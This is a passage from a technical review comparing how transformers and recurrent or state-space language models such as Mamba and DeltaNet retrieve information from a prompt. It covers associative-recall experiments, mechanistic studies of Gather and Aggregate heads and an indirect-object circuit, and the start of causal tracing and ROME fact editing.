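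The results were similar when the models had to find a short run of letters in a string and return what followed it. After training on strings of up to 30 letters, the transformers lost little accuracy on strings of up to 100, while the recurrent models did poorly beyond 30. But in the easier version, where the run came before the string, the recurrent models beat the transformers that used ALiBi or no positional encoding.

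### Repeated word pairs in ordinary text

Language models rarely have to repeat a whole string. Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, looked for where in ordinary text attention has an advantage. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. They did not test Mamba and compared attention mostly with gated convolutions, which mix distant tokens using long filters that stay the same for every text.

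The measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Simran Arora and colleagues separated out the tokens that complete a pair of neighbouring tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as the surname when a full name appears for the second time. They left out pairs that were common in the training data, since a model could have memorised those.

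The repeated pairs made up 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions. For example, an attention model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16 on these tokens, compared with 5.00 for a slightly larger gated convolution model called Hyena. On all other tokens, Hyena did slightly better. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on the repeated pairs than an attention model with 70 million.

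Gated convolutions had achieved perfect scores on synthetic tests of associative recall, so their weaker results on real text were unexpected. Each of those tests had a single query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Simran Arora and colleagues therefore devised multi-query associative recall, now the standard test, in which the model must answer several queries at varying positions and the vocabulary is larger than the width of the model (the length of its residual vectors). Gated convolutions fell behind attention on this harder version, as they had on real text.

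### Recall and the size of the state

In the paper that introduced the Based architecture, Simran Arora and colleagues used the task again to compare models with memories of different sizes. They trained six kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 key-value pairs, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. For each kind, they varied the settings that determine how much memory the model carries from one token to the next.

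A larger state almost always improved recall within each kind of model. Attention scored perfectly, but its cache grows with the text. Among the existing models with a small state, Mamba recalled the most for a given amount of memory, and Hyena and the related model H3 recalled far less. The Based model, which combines linear attention over the whole text with softmax attention over a short window, typically the last 64 tokens, did better than Mamba.

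Based combines sliding-window attention with linear attention, and neither does well alone. Sliding-window attention cannot retrieve a key-value pair that has left the window, and linear attention performed poorly on recall even though its state covers the whole text. Simran Arora and colleagues suspected that linear attention is too imprecise to compare and shift neighbouring tokens, which the window does well.

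The sweep's results are consistent with the theorem that recall needs a state proportional in size to the number of pairs. But the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences, so a low score could mean either that the state was full or that the model's method did not carry over to longer text. Jelassi and colleagues' copying experiment shows that a model's method can fail completely on longer text.

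### Retrieving a sequence and retrieving a position

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) added hybrid models to the comparison. Its models all had 150 to 160 million parameters. One type of hybrid placed a transformer block after every one to four Mamba blocks, and another ran attention and Mamba side by side in each layer.

In the first task, the model reads a string of up to 100 tokens, then two tokens from that string, and must return the three tokens that followed them. The hybrids needed the least data to learn this, about a tenth of what pure SSMs needed. A transformer with RoPE fell between the two, while one without positional encoding needed as much data as the SSMs. Enlarging the state helped both Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, but neither matched the RoPE transformer, even with the largest state tested.

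On strings of up to 1,000 tokens, however, Mamba-2 did better than the RoPE transformer and about as well as the transformer without positional encoding. This differs from the sharp contrast that Jelassi and colleagues found, and suggests that a transformer's advantage on longer text depends a good deal on its positional encoding. The hybrids were nearly perfect until the strings were ten times as long as in training, although Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose the versions with the most attention layers for this test.

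Another test used strings in which the query occurred several times, each with a different continuation. When the query came before the string, Mamba-2 returned the continuation of the last occurrence in more than 80% of cases. A state that is overwritten at each match would produce this result. Transformers and the hybrids with alternating layers did not favor the last occurrence in this way.

The second task reversed the order of difficulty. The model reads 200 tokens, then one of them again, and has to give that token's position in the string using a special set of number tokens. Transformers with RoPE needed about 7 million examples to learn the task, and the hybrids about 12 million. Pure SSMs had not learned it after 20 million examples, whatever the size of their state.

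Early in training, the SSMs could already answer for tokens near the beginning or end of the string, while the transformer's accuracy was still at chance. They then slowly learned positions closer to the middle. In the SSMs, the vectors for neighbouring position numbers ended up close together, along a spiral. Transformers showed no such order and learned all positions at about the same time. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the spiral slows learning, but their evidence is correlational.

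### Learning rates and proportions

These results all depend on how well the researchers trained each model. For *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) carried out more than 3,000 training runs and paid particular attention to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step.

Attention solved multi-query recall over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored close to 100% in a narrow band of learning rates and close to zero at most others. *Zoology* tried more widely spaced values, which can miss that band. After a finer search, two-layer Mamba models solved the task on texts much longer than the model's width, a setting in which earlier work had found that recurrent models failed. Hyena also improved, but it remained well behind attention at small widths.

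Okpekpe and Orvieto then repeated the copying task with Jelassi and colleagues' code. A Mamba model with 12 layers, a width of 1,024 and 80 million parameters never produced a correct copy. Doubling the layers brought it to 150 million parameters and 16% accuracy. Widening the 12-layer model to 1,408 instead also gave 150 million parameters, but accuracy rose to 100%, the same as a transformer of that size.

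If both models have the same number of state entries per channel, total state is proportional to the number of layers times the width. By this estimate, the wide model succeeded with only about 70% as much total state as the deep model that failed, so total state cannot explain the difference. The wide model did have more state per layer, which may matter because each query reads from a single layer.

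These results weaken the claim that Mamba needs a hundred times as much data to learn copying, since a badly proportioned or badly tuned model will always seem slow to learn. They provide little evidence about Mamba's collapse on longer strings, because Okpekpe and Orvieto report no copying tests on strings longer than those used in training.

They conclude that the two architectures differ mainly in how easy they are to train, and much less in what they can express. That is plausible for the texts tested, which had at most 512 tokens and 64 pairs. It cannot be true for texts of every length, because better training does not remove the counting bound.

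DeltaNet, which is also recurrent, trained well over about as wide a range of learning rates as a transformer did. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay narrows this range in Mamba and Mamba-2, because it shrinks the training signal from distant tokens along with their contribution to the state.

### Changing one component at a time

Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which part matters for recall. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Boesch and Wee (2026) changed one part at a time in single-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. The models had to recall up to 32 pairs, or one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. The linear attention models described earlier reached their limit at the same ratio, although the values here came from a set of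 only 26.

One part was the short convolution, which here spans four tokens and adds no recurrent state. Another was the delta rule's subtraction step, or removal term. Boesch and Wee switched this term on and off in the update rule of RWKV-7, which also gives each key component its own decay. The table shows the share of 32 pairs recalled, averaged over at least ten runs with different random starting points.

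| Update rule | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7, removal term off | 0.390 | 0.958 |
| Mamba-2 (plain reimplementation) | 0.151 | 0.592 |

The convolution made the largest difference in every row. The removal term added 0.26 without the convolution and about 0.03 with it. Many earlier comparisons tested Mamba, which includes a convolution, against recurrent layers without one. Boesch and Wee argue that those comparisons mostly measured the effect of the convolution.

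Decay had no measurable effect on recall. DeltaNet without decay averaged a recall score of 0.561 over 20 runs, but individual runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.93. In the first three runs, decay had appeared to reduce recall, and the preprint's discussion still cites the figure from those runs, although the later runs contradict it.

All the numbers in the table come from one learning rate. At a higher rate, Gated DeltaNet rose from 0.518 to 0.870 without the convolution and reached 0.999 with it. The convolution therefore added 0.13 when the model was well tuned, compared with 0.47 in the table. Since the state size never changed, much of the apparent shortage of memory was due to poor training. The table also understates Mamba-2's performance. The official implementation reached 0.955 with the convolution and a well-chosen learning rate.

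Mamba-2 without its convolution never got above 0.172, even with tuning. Every variant solved the task in models four times as wide, so these differences appear only when the state is small.

### Four pairs and many distractors

Boesch and Wee's next test needed much less storage. The model read four key-value pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens in the same format, and finally one of the four keys. This time the model had two layers, and the texts were 64, 128 and 256 tokens long.

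Attention scored 100%, while the recurrent models scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in all 45 runs, close to the 1.9% expected by chance. One of these models, the Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly with just one layer, so four pairs should have fitted easily. The pairs also can't have faded with distance, because the recurrent models scored no better at 64 tokens than at 256.

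Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference. To succeed, the model has to write the four pairs to its state and keep the distractors out. Training gave it feedback only on the final token, which was apparently too little for it to learn what to ignore.

To test this explanation, they kept the architecture the same and changed the training examples. They varied the distance between the pairs and the query at random, from zero to the full length, so some examples had few or no distractors. With this change, which they call a distance curriculum, the same Gated DeltaNet that had scored 2.1% reached 100% at the full distance.

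With the curriculum, seven of ten runs got above 80%. When the model instead received feedback on more queries per text but the distance stayed fixed, only one run in ten reached that level. Most of these models were bidirectional, meaning they read the text both forwards and backwards, which an ordinary language model doesn't do. A version that read only forwards succeeded in five of ten runs. Attention with RoPE, trained on the same varied distances, succeeded in six, so attention had no clear advantage at this stage.

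Longer texts needed a more careful schedule for the distance. At 256 tokens, with distractors that reused the original keys, random distances failed in all nine runs, while increasing the distance steadily during training worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance steadily failed in all six runs. Boesch and Wee then increased it only while the model's accuracy stayed above 60%, and all six runs succeeded.

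This is good evidence that a recurrent model can fail at retrieval for reasons unrelated to the size of its state. It is less clear how widely the remedy works. Boesch and Wee report that a similar schedule also worked when they converted pretrained transformers with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent models. But the converted models could retrieve only tokens from the range used in that training, and their accuracy on other tokens was back at chance. This suggests that they had not learned a general method of retrieval.

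### Where a model binds a key to its value

Two models with the same score may solve the task in different ways. For example, given the text "K 4 R 7 M 2" and the query "R", a model has to answer 7. The token 7 alone contains no information about R, so some part of the model must first combine information about the two.

Transformers usually use two steps, known as induction, to recall which token followed an earlier one. If 7 came after R, a head in one layer copies information about R to the position of 7. When R appears again as the query, a head in a later layer matches it to that information and returns 7. A single layer of attention can't complete both steps. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, it scored 2% at recall, and making it wider did not help. Adding a short convolution to the keys raised the score to 99%, since the key at the position of 7 then contains information about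 R. Adding one to the values alone worked equally well, which this explanation does not account for.

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find where different architectures connect a key to its value. They trained small models on texts with 32 key-value pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, followed by a dividing token and a single query. They then corrupted the text by replacing the key that matched the query. For example, the text might become "K 4 D 7 M 2", which has no match for the query "R".

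Next they ran the model on the corrupted text but restored one activation from the original run, between the first and second layers, at the position of the key, the value or the query. They then measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

If restoring the value position recovers the answer, the first layer must already have moved information about the key to the value, as induction requires. If restoring the query position recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer and moved it to the query. If restoring the key position recovers it, the second layer still has to retrieve the answer. The results for models of width 256, in per cent, were clear.

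| Model | Original text | Key corrupted | Key position restored | Value position restored | Query position restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based recover only at the value position, so both use induction. This version of Based alternates layers of short convolution, which do the binding, with layers of linear attention, which do the lookup. Mamba and DeltaNet recover only at the query position, so their first layer does both the binding and the lookup, except in one narrow Mamba model, of width 32, where the second layer did both.

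The result affects where a researcher can change what a model has stored about a prompt. In the transformer, the association between R and 7 is at the position of 7 between the two layers, and a researcher can replace it there. In Mamba, replacing the activation at that point does not change the answer, because the first layer has already used the association.

### What the short convolution does in Mamba

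Aryaman Arora and colleagues next varied the short convolution in Mamba's first layer. The convolution normally covers four tokens, but Mamba could still learn the task when it covered only two. Mamba failed without the convolution, or when the convolution covered only one token and so couldn't mix information between tokens.

They then repeated the patching experiment on the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution had moved information about a key to the next key. They had expected to find it one token earlier, at the key's value, as in a transformer. In the example, information about R arrives at M. A four-token filter ending at M covers 4, R, 7 and M, so it can collect the key and its value together.

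Mamba uses the output of its convolution to compute both what it writes to the state and how it writes it. When that output contains both the key R and its value 7, the layer can store 7 under R in a single update. The recurrence then only has to keep the association and return 7 when R appears again. Aryaman Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction in two steps within one layer, and that the SSM handles only the retrieval.

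A two-token filter does not reach back from M to R, so the next key can't be the only position where a model can join a key to its value. The Mamba models with that filter presumably join them at the value's position.

Okpekpe and Orvieto, however, found that the convolution made little difference. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99% with it and 98% without it. Without the convolution, everything the layer writes at the position of 7 depends on 7 alone, so no single update can join it to R. They do not identify how the model joins the two instead. They made 50 passes over the data, compared with 16 by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, and each of their texts contained several queries, which gave the model more feedback. Boesch and Wee found that tuning could largely replace the convolution in Gated DeltaNet but not in their very small Mamba-2. Together, the experiments suggest that the convolution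 makes binding much easier to learn, and that some recurrent layers can learn it without a convolution.

### Keys and values that are not neighbours

A short filter is well suited to associative recall because each value comes directly after its key. In language, the distance between related words varies. In "The parcel that came on Monday was from Nadia", for example, several words separate the parcel from its sender.

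Aryaman Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to capture this. They generate each text from a random grammar, which builds it as a tree of symbols. Given a symbol, the model must then find the one linked to it in the tree. Linked symbols can be any number of tokens apart, so the model cannot find one by counting back a fixed distance from the other.

Mamba, the recurrent model that this change could have hurt most, matched or beat every other architecture at every width. As before, attention and Based used induction, and the other recurrent models mostly found the answer within a single layer.

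Removing Mamba's short convolution now had a much smaller effect. At width 256, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based did. However, it used a different method. Restoring the value position now recovered the correct answer, which means that the first layer was binding keys to values and the second was looking them up. Without the convolution, Mamba had learned the same two-layer induction as a transformer, using recurrent layers for both steps.

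The same recurrence can bind and retrieve within one layer or split these steps across two, depending on the task and on whether a convolution is available. Aryaman Arora and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may explain why researchers have found induction-like mechanisms, such as Gather-and-Aggregate heads, in Mamba models trained on natural language. Their experiments cover only small models and synthetic texts, each with a single question at the end. In ordinary writing, new information keeps arriving between references to earlier text.

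## Retrieval from the prompt in pretrained models

The small models in the experiments above were trained on a single task. A pretrained language model learns to retrieve information from its prompt only because this sometimes helps it predict ordinary text, so its score on a retrieval test depends on what it learned in training as well as on its memory capacity.

### Phone books, web pages and needles

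*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison at a realistic scale. It tested a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. In the phone book test, the model is given a list of names and numbers, followed by two solved examples, and must then give one person's number. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Both SSMs began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and a Mamba-2 trained on three times as much text had the same problem.

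When the SSMs gave a wrong number, it usually shared several digits with the right one, in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this fuzzy memory, and it is the kind of error one would expect if entries in the state interfere with each other. But interference probably doesn't explain all the errors. The SSMs did better when the prompt gave the name before the phone book, which greatly reduces the memory needed, but they still made mistakes on phone books well within their training length.

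Recurrent layers have improved since then. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares models built with several newer ones to a transformer. All the models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The table's first column gives the average score on nine tests of common sense and language understanding. The other columns show how often a model answered a trivia question about an accompanying document, extracted a detail from a web page (SWDE) or a medical report (FDA), and found the number stored under one of several keys in a text of about 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

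| Model | Common sense | Trivia | Web page | Medical report | One of several keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.6 | 62.8 | 48.2 | 65.7 | 77.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| DeltaNet | 54.3 | 60.3 | 29.6 | 27.4 | 30.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 54.7 | 62.3 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| KDA | 54.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 20.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 24.5 | 27.9 | 23.8 |

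The six models score equally well on common sense and nearly equally well on trivia, perhaps because they can answer some trivia questions from their weights. The transformer is far ahead on the tasks in the last three columns, which require details that a model could hardly know from training.

*Integral DeltaNet* proposes adding a second state that keeps a running average of the first. With three overlapping keys, like those in the earlier example, a single state cannot give all three answers, but two states can if the query determines how much the layer reads from each. Adding the second state to KDA raised its average score over six document tasks from 35.4% to 37.3%, compared with 45.6% for the transformer. The second state also doubles the memory for heads of a given size.

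*Mamba-3* (2026) reports similar results for the newest Mamba. The standard model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beats a transformer on the usual language tests, 56.4% to 55.4%. But the transformer is better at retrieving information from the prompt, scoring 48.9% to Mamba-3's 28.5% on web pages and 58.4% to 23.4% on medical reports. A Mamba-3 variant with a state of the same size, but four writes and four reads per token, reaches 36.3% on web pages, so part of the shortfall comes from how a layer uses its state.

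Mamba-2 appears in both papers, and its scores on web pages and medical reports are about ten points higher in the second. The papers used different model sizes, tokenisers and training lengths, so a difference of a few points between recurrent designs means little, but the transformer leads by more than that on these two tasks in both papers. Tuning may still explain some of this lead, since each paper used a single training recipe for all its models, and small recurrent models are often sensitive to the learning rate.

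Attention can also fail when a text is longer than those used in training. At twice their training length, the transformers in both papers scored 0% on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a fact in a long text. Gated DeltaNet-2 still found 97.8% of the needles in the easiest version. *Mamba-3* names the positional encoding RoPE as a likely cause, which fits the trouble Pantazopoulos and colleagues had with RoPE in small transformers.

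### Multiple choice as a lookup task

MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, is usually treated as a test of knowledge, but it also involves a lookup in the prompt. The prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the letter of the right one.

On multiple-choice questions with five solved examples in the prompt, the transformer that Waleffe and colleagues trained scored 46.3%. Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%, only slightly better than guessing. They then removed the options from the prompt and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. With this method, the transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The SSMs apparently contained as much knowledge as the transformer but could not use it to produce the letter of the correct option.

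More training largely closed the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer on multiple-choice questions, although it had not helped with finding a number in a phone book. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% on the multiple-choice questions and the transformer scored 50.1%. Choosing among four short answers is a much easier lookup than finding one phone number among hundreds.

### Two heads in Llama

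Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, searched for the parts of a model that pick the answer letter. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers, and removed layers one at a time, starting from the last. The model's average score on six knowledge tests, which score the full text of each answer, fell steadily. Its MMLU accuracy stayed about the same until one particular layer was removed, then collapsed.

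Just before the collapse, the model still had 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Bick and colleagues removed each layer in turn, putting it back before removing the next. Removing either layer 16 or layer 17 ruined MMLU accuracy but barely affected the knowledge tests. They then switched off individual attention heads in these two layers. The shortened model scored 66.3% on MMLU when the only heads left active in the two layers were head 22 in layer 16 and head 24 in layer 17. With only one of those heads active, or neither, it scored about 25%, the rate for guessing.

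The head in layer 16 is called a Gather head. At the line break after each option, it attends to the tokens of that option, so the vector at the line break summarizes the option, such as "B. Access Point". The head in layer 17 is called an Aggregate head. At the end of the prompt, it attends to the four summaries and gives the most weight to the one for the correct answer. That summary includes the option's letter, which the model can then output.

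Both heads also contribute to lookups outside multiple choice. Given a dictionary of 20 key-value pairs, the full Llama model returned the right value in 85.6% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76% without the Gather head and 62% without the Aggregate head. The Aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew. The full model could still do most of these lookups after losing either head, so other heads must be able to do the same work.

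Bick and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that MMLU mainly measures retrieval. They reason that the shortened model did well on MMLU but scored only 39% on the knowledge tests, where guessing would give about 33%. But a model can't answer two thirds of MMLU's questions without knowing a good deal about the subjects. More likely, the missing layers help turn knowledge into fluent text, which matters when a test scores the probability of a whole answer but hardly matters when it scores a single letter.

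### The same pattern without attention

A Mamba layer has no attention weights, but the implicit attention weights described earlier can be computed for each of its channels. Bick and colleagues repeated the search in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses Mamba layers, and in Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2 layers with larger heads. MMLU accuracy again depended on two layers, and keeping a few of their heads or channels preserved most of it. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent for the shortened models.

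| Model | Both kinds of head kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Llama needed one Gather head and one Aggregate head, and Llamba needed one Gather head and two Aggregate heads. Falcon-Mamba needed four of the 8,192 channels in each layer.

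To test whether these heads work by gathering and aggregating, Bick and colleagues restricted what the heads could read. The Gather heads could combine only tokens within one option, and the Aggregate heads could read only the summaries. According to the paper, accuracy did not drop in any of the three models, so this mechanism is sufficient for MMLU.

Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that SSMs develop this method independently. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B (distillation), so it is less surprising that its Gather and Aggregate heads are in the same layers, 16 and 17. In both SSMs, accuracy remained well above chance when only one of the two kinds of head was missing. Some of their retrieval must therefore use another mechanism, which the shortened Llama lacked.

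The implicit attention weights in the SSMs are also less sharply focused. Their Gather heads take in tokens from neighbouring options, and their Aggregate heads read both the summaries and the tokens next to them. This fits the formula for these weights, which contains no softmax.

### How much of the gap a few heads explain

The strongest evidence that a few heads matter this much comes from moving them into another model. Bick and colleagues trained a separate Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled the copies without training them together. The assembled model did nearly as well as Llama on the knowledge tests (64% against 69%) but scored only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then replaced one copied layer at a time with the original. Most replacements had little effect or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring only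 head 24 in that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 raised it to 50%, the same as restoring the whole layer.

Two attention heads closed half the gap on MMLU. From this and the sharper attention in Llama, Bick and colleagues argue that SSMs fall behind transformers because their Aggregate heads are weak, and that the rest of an SSM is about as good as the rest of a transformer. In hybrid models, the Aggregate heads that matter are in the attention layers.

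In a second experiment, they ranked heads by their effect on dictionary lookups and disabled the top ones in complete models. Disabling 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 27.3% to 9.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the question format. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.3% when the questions were part of a chat, but only from 54.9% to 47.3% in the usual format, which scores the text of each answer.

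Llamba-8B lost less than three points on MMLU even with 30 heads disabled. Bick and colleagues infer that SSMs spread retrieval over many weak heads. Llamba-3B fits this account less well, because it lost ten points when its top ten heads were disabled, while a Llama of similar size lost seven. It is also unclear which heads they disabled in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper cites its ranking as evidence for heads 24 and 27 in layer 17, but the list it prints for that model includes no heads from that layer.

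A bigger problem for the argument is that the complete Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, scored 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. SSM heads can evidently aggregate well enough to choose among four options. But the same model scored 20.0% on extracting details from web pages, compared with 90.8% for Llama. Bick and colleagues can show how retrieval works best on MMLU, though the two architectures differ more on other tasks. They did not run the transplant on web pages or phone books, where a model has to distinguish many more details and restoring two heads might help much less.

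### One layer or two

Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that in small Mamba models trained on associative recall, a single layer usually did both the binding and the lookup. The pretrained models split these steps between two layers. Bick and colleagues attribute this difference to the setting, since the small models had at most three layers and were trained only on synthetic tasks.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. A short convolution can join a key to the single-token value next to it, but an MMLU option can be many tokens long, and a filter that spans four tokens cannot summarise it. Some layer has to summarise the option first, and a pretrained model has many layers that could do so. Distance can't be the only reason, because Mamba also mostly used one layer on Associative Treecall, where related tokens can be far apart, although each item was still a single token.

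The two studies also used different methods. Aryaman Arora and colleagues patched activations, while Bick and colleagues removed components and measured the loss. Removal can show that a model relies on two stages for MMLU, but the same model might still handle simpler lookups in one stage. For the SSMs, the evidence for two stages comes only from multiple-choice questions.

### Following a name through Mamba-370M

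*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a simpler lookup in a pretrained Mamba, using sentences such as "Then Nadia, Omar and Ruth went to the office. Ruth and Nadia gave a necklace to". The model should continue with Omar, the indirect object and the only one of the three not named again. Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, gets about 96% of these sentences right. The patching experiments paired each sentence with a copy in which one name was changed so that the correct answer was different.

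Three experiments pointed to layer 39. Patching its input changed the answer more than patching any other layer except layer 0, and the same two layers stood out when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set each layer's output to zero. In the third experiment, they stopped every layer from passing on the information that distinguished the two sentences, then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also needed every time, but layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases, so most of layer 0's contribution happens within each token position.

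In layer 39, the short convolution moves each name one position forward. Information about Nadia enters the recurrent state at the comma after her name, and information about Omar enters at the word "and". The state then carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the layer adds it to the residual stream. The layer's output at earlier positions has almost no effect on the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why the names move forward. Aryaman Arora and colleagues saw something similar in small Mamba models, where information about a key ended up one token past its value.

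Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed the model's answer by editing what enters the state. For each name and each place in the sentence, they averaged the activations that the convolution passes to the recurrence. Then, at the position after a name, they subtracted that name's average and added another name's. This changed the model's preference as intended more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the layer represents names as directions that can be added and subtracted.

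The averages for the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable, so an average taken from the first position also worked in the third. They were much less compatible with the averages for the two repeated names. The convolution in layer 39 can't explain this difference because its filter in this model reaches back only two tokens, too few to distinguish the last name in the second sentence from the last name in the first. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeated names. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, but the study did not examine what it does.

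Layer 39 thus resembles the small Mamba models. Its convolution passes along single-token names, its state stores them, and the same layer retrieves the answer at the end. This fits the idea that a pretrained SSM needs a separate gathering layer mainly for items several tokens long. But the comparison is loose, because Mamba-370M is much smaller than Falcon-Mamba and needs at least one earlier layer to mark the repetitions.

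### Adapting the tools

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested whether methods for finding circuits in transformers also work on Mamba. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Most of the methods worked because Mamba has the same additive residual stream as a transformer. A researcher can therefore change what one layer sends to another by subtracting the first layer's original contribution and adding its contribution from a counterpart sentence.

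Knockout needed more work because a Mamba layer moves information between tokens through both a convolution and a recurrence. The convolution comes first, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced its input at every position with the input from the counterpart sentence. This blocks both routes, but it only removes information that differs between the two sentences.

They also adapted edge attribution patching, a method that estimates the importance of every connection between layers at once. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sending layer's output by the gradient at the receiving layer, which indicates how strongly a small change there would affect the answer. The usual version sums these scores over all tokens, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept a separate score for each position to see which token a connection was needed for. In the circuit they found this way, cutting every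 connection leaving layer 39 except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

ACDC, a slower method that tests connections one at a time, also worked. Applying it to each part of the convolution filter as a separate component confirmed that layer 39 moves the names forward.

### Tracing a route without an attention map

To see how Llama-3.1-8B retrieves an answer from an MMLU prompt, an analyst can begin with the attention weights. In layer 16, head 22 attends from the line break after one of the options to the option's words. In layer 17, head 24 attends from the end of the prompt to that line break. These weights suggest that information about the option moves to the line break and then to the end of the prompt. Heads also attend to tokens that contribute nothing useful, so the analyst still has to switch these two heads off to check whether the answer depends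 on this route.

An SSM's implicit attention weights are a poorer guide to retrieval than a transformer's attention weights. Falcon-Mamba has 64 layers with 8,192 channels each. Each channel has its own table of weights, so the model has more than half a million tables, compared with 1,024 in Llama. The weights are also spread over neighbouring tokens.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso began with a similar map of Mamba-370M, measuring how closely each token's contribution to the state in layer 39 resembled the state at later tokens. The strongest traces began one token after each name. The map could not show whether an earlier layer had already moved the names or the convolution in layer 39 was moving them. They determined which by patching each part of the convolution filter separately. They needed two more rounds of patching, on the state and on the layer's output, to find how far the names travel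 and where the layer passes them on.

These interventions also restrict which prompts a researcher can study, whereas an attention map can be read from any single prompt. Averaging the effect of a patch at a given position only makes sense if that position plays the same role in every sentence, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso limited those experiments to three sentence templates with the names in the same places.

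## Finding and editing facts stored in the weights

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must recall the fact from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Most methods for finding and changing such facts come from work on transformers in 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since repeated the main experiments on Mamba.

### Restoring a fact in a damaged run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a transformer on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In further runs they kept the noise but restored one saved activation at a time, and measured how much of the answer's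 probability came back.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) reports an experiment on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise was added to the embeddings of the subject's name, and individual activations were then restored to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is expected because the model is about to give its answer there.

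Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and output stored facts about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting one fact

To test this account, they changed stored facts directly with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP expands the residual vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ to return it to its original size. ROME treats $W$ as a store of associations in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is a value.

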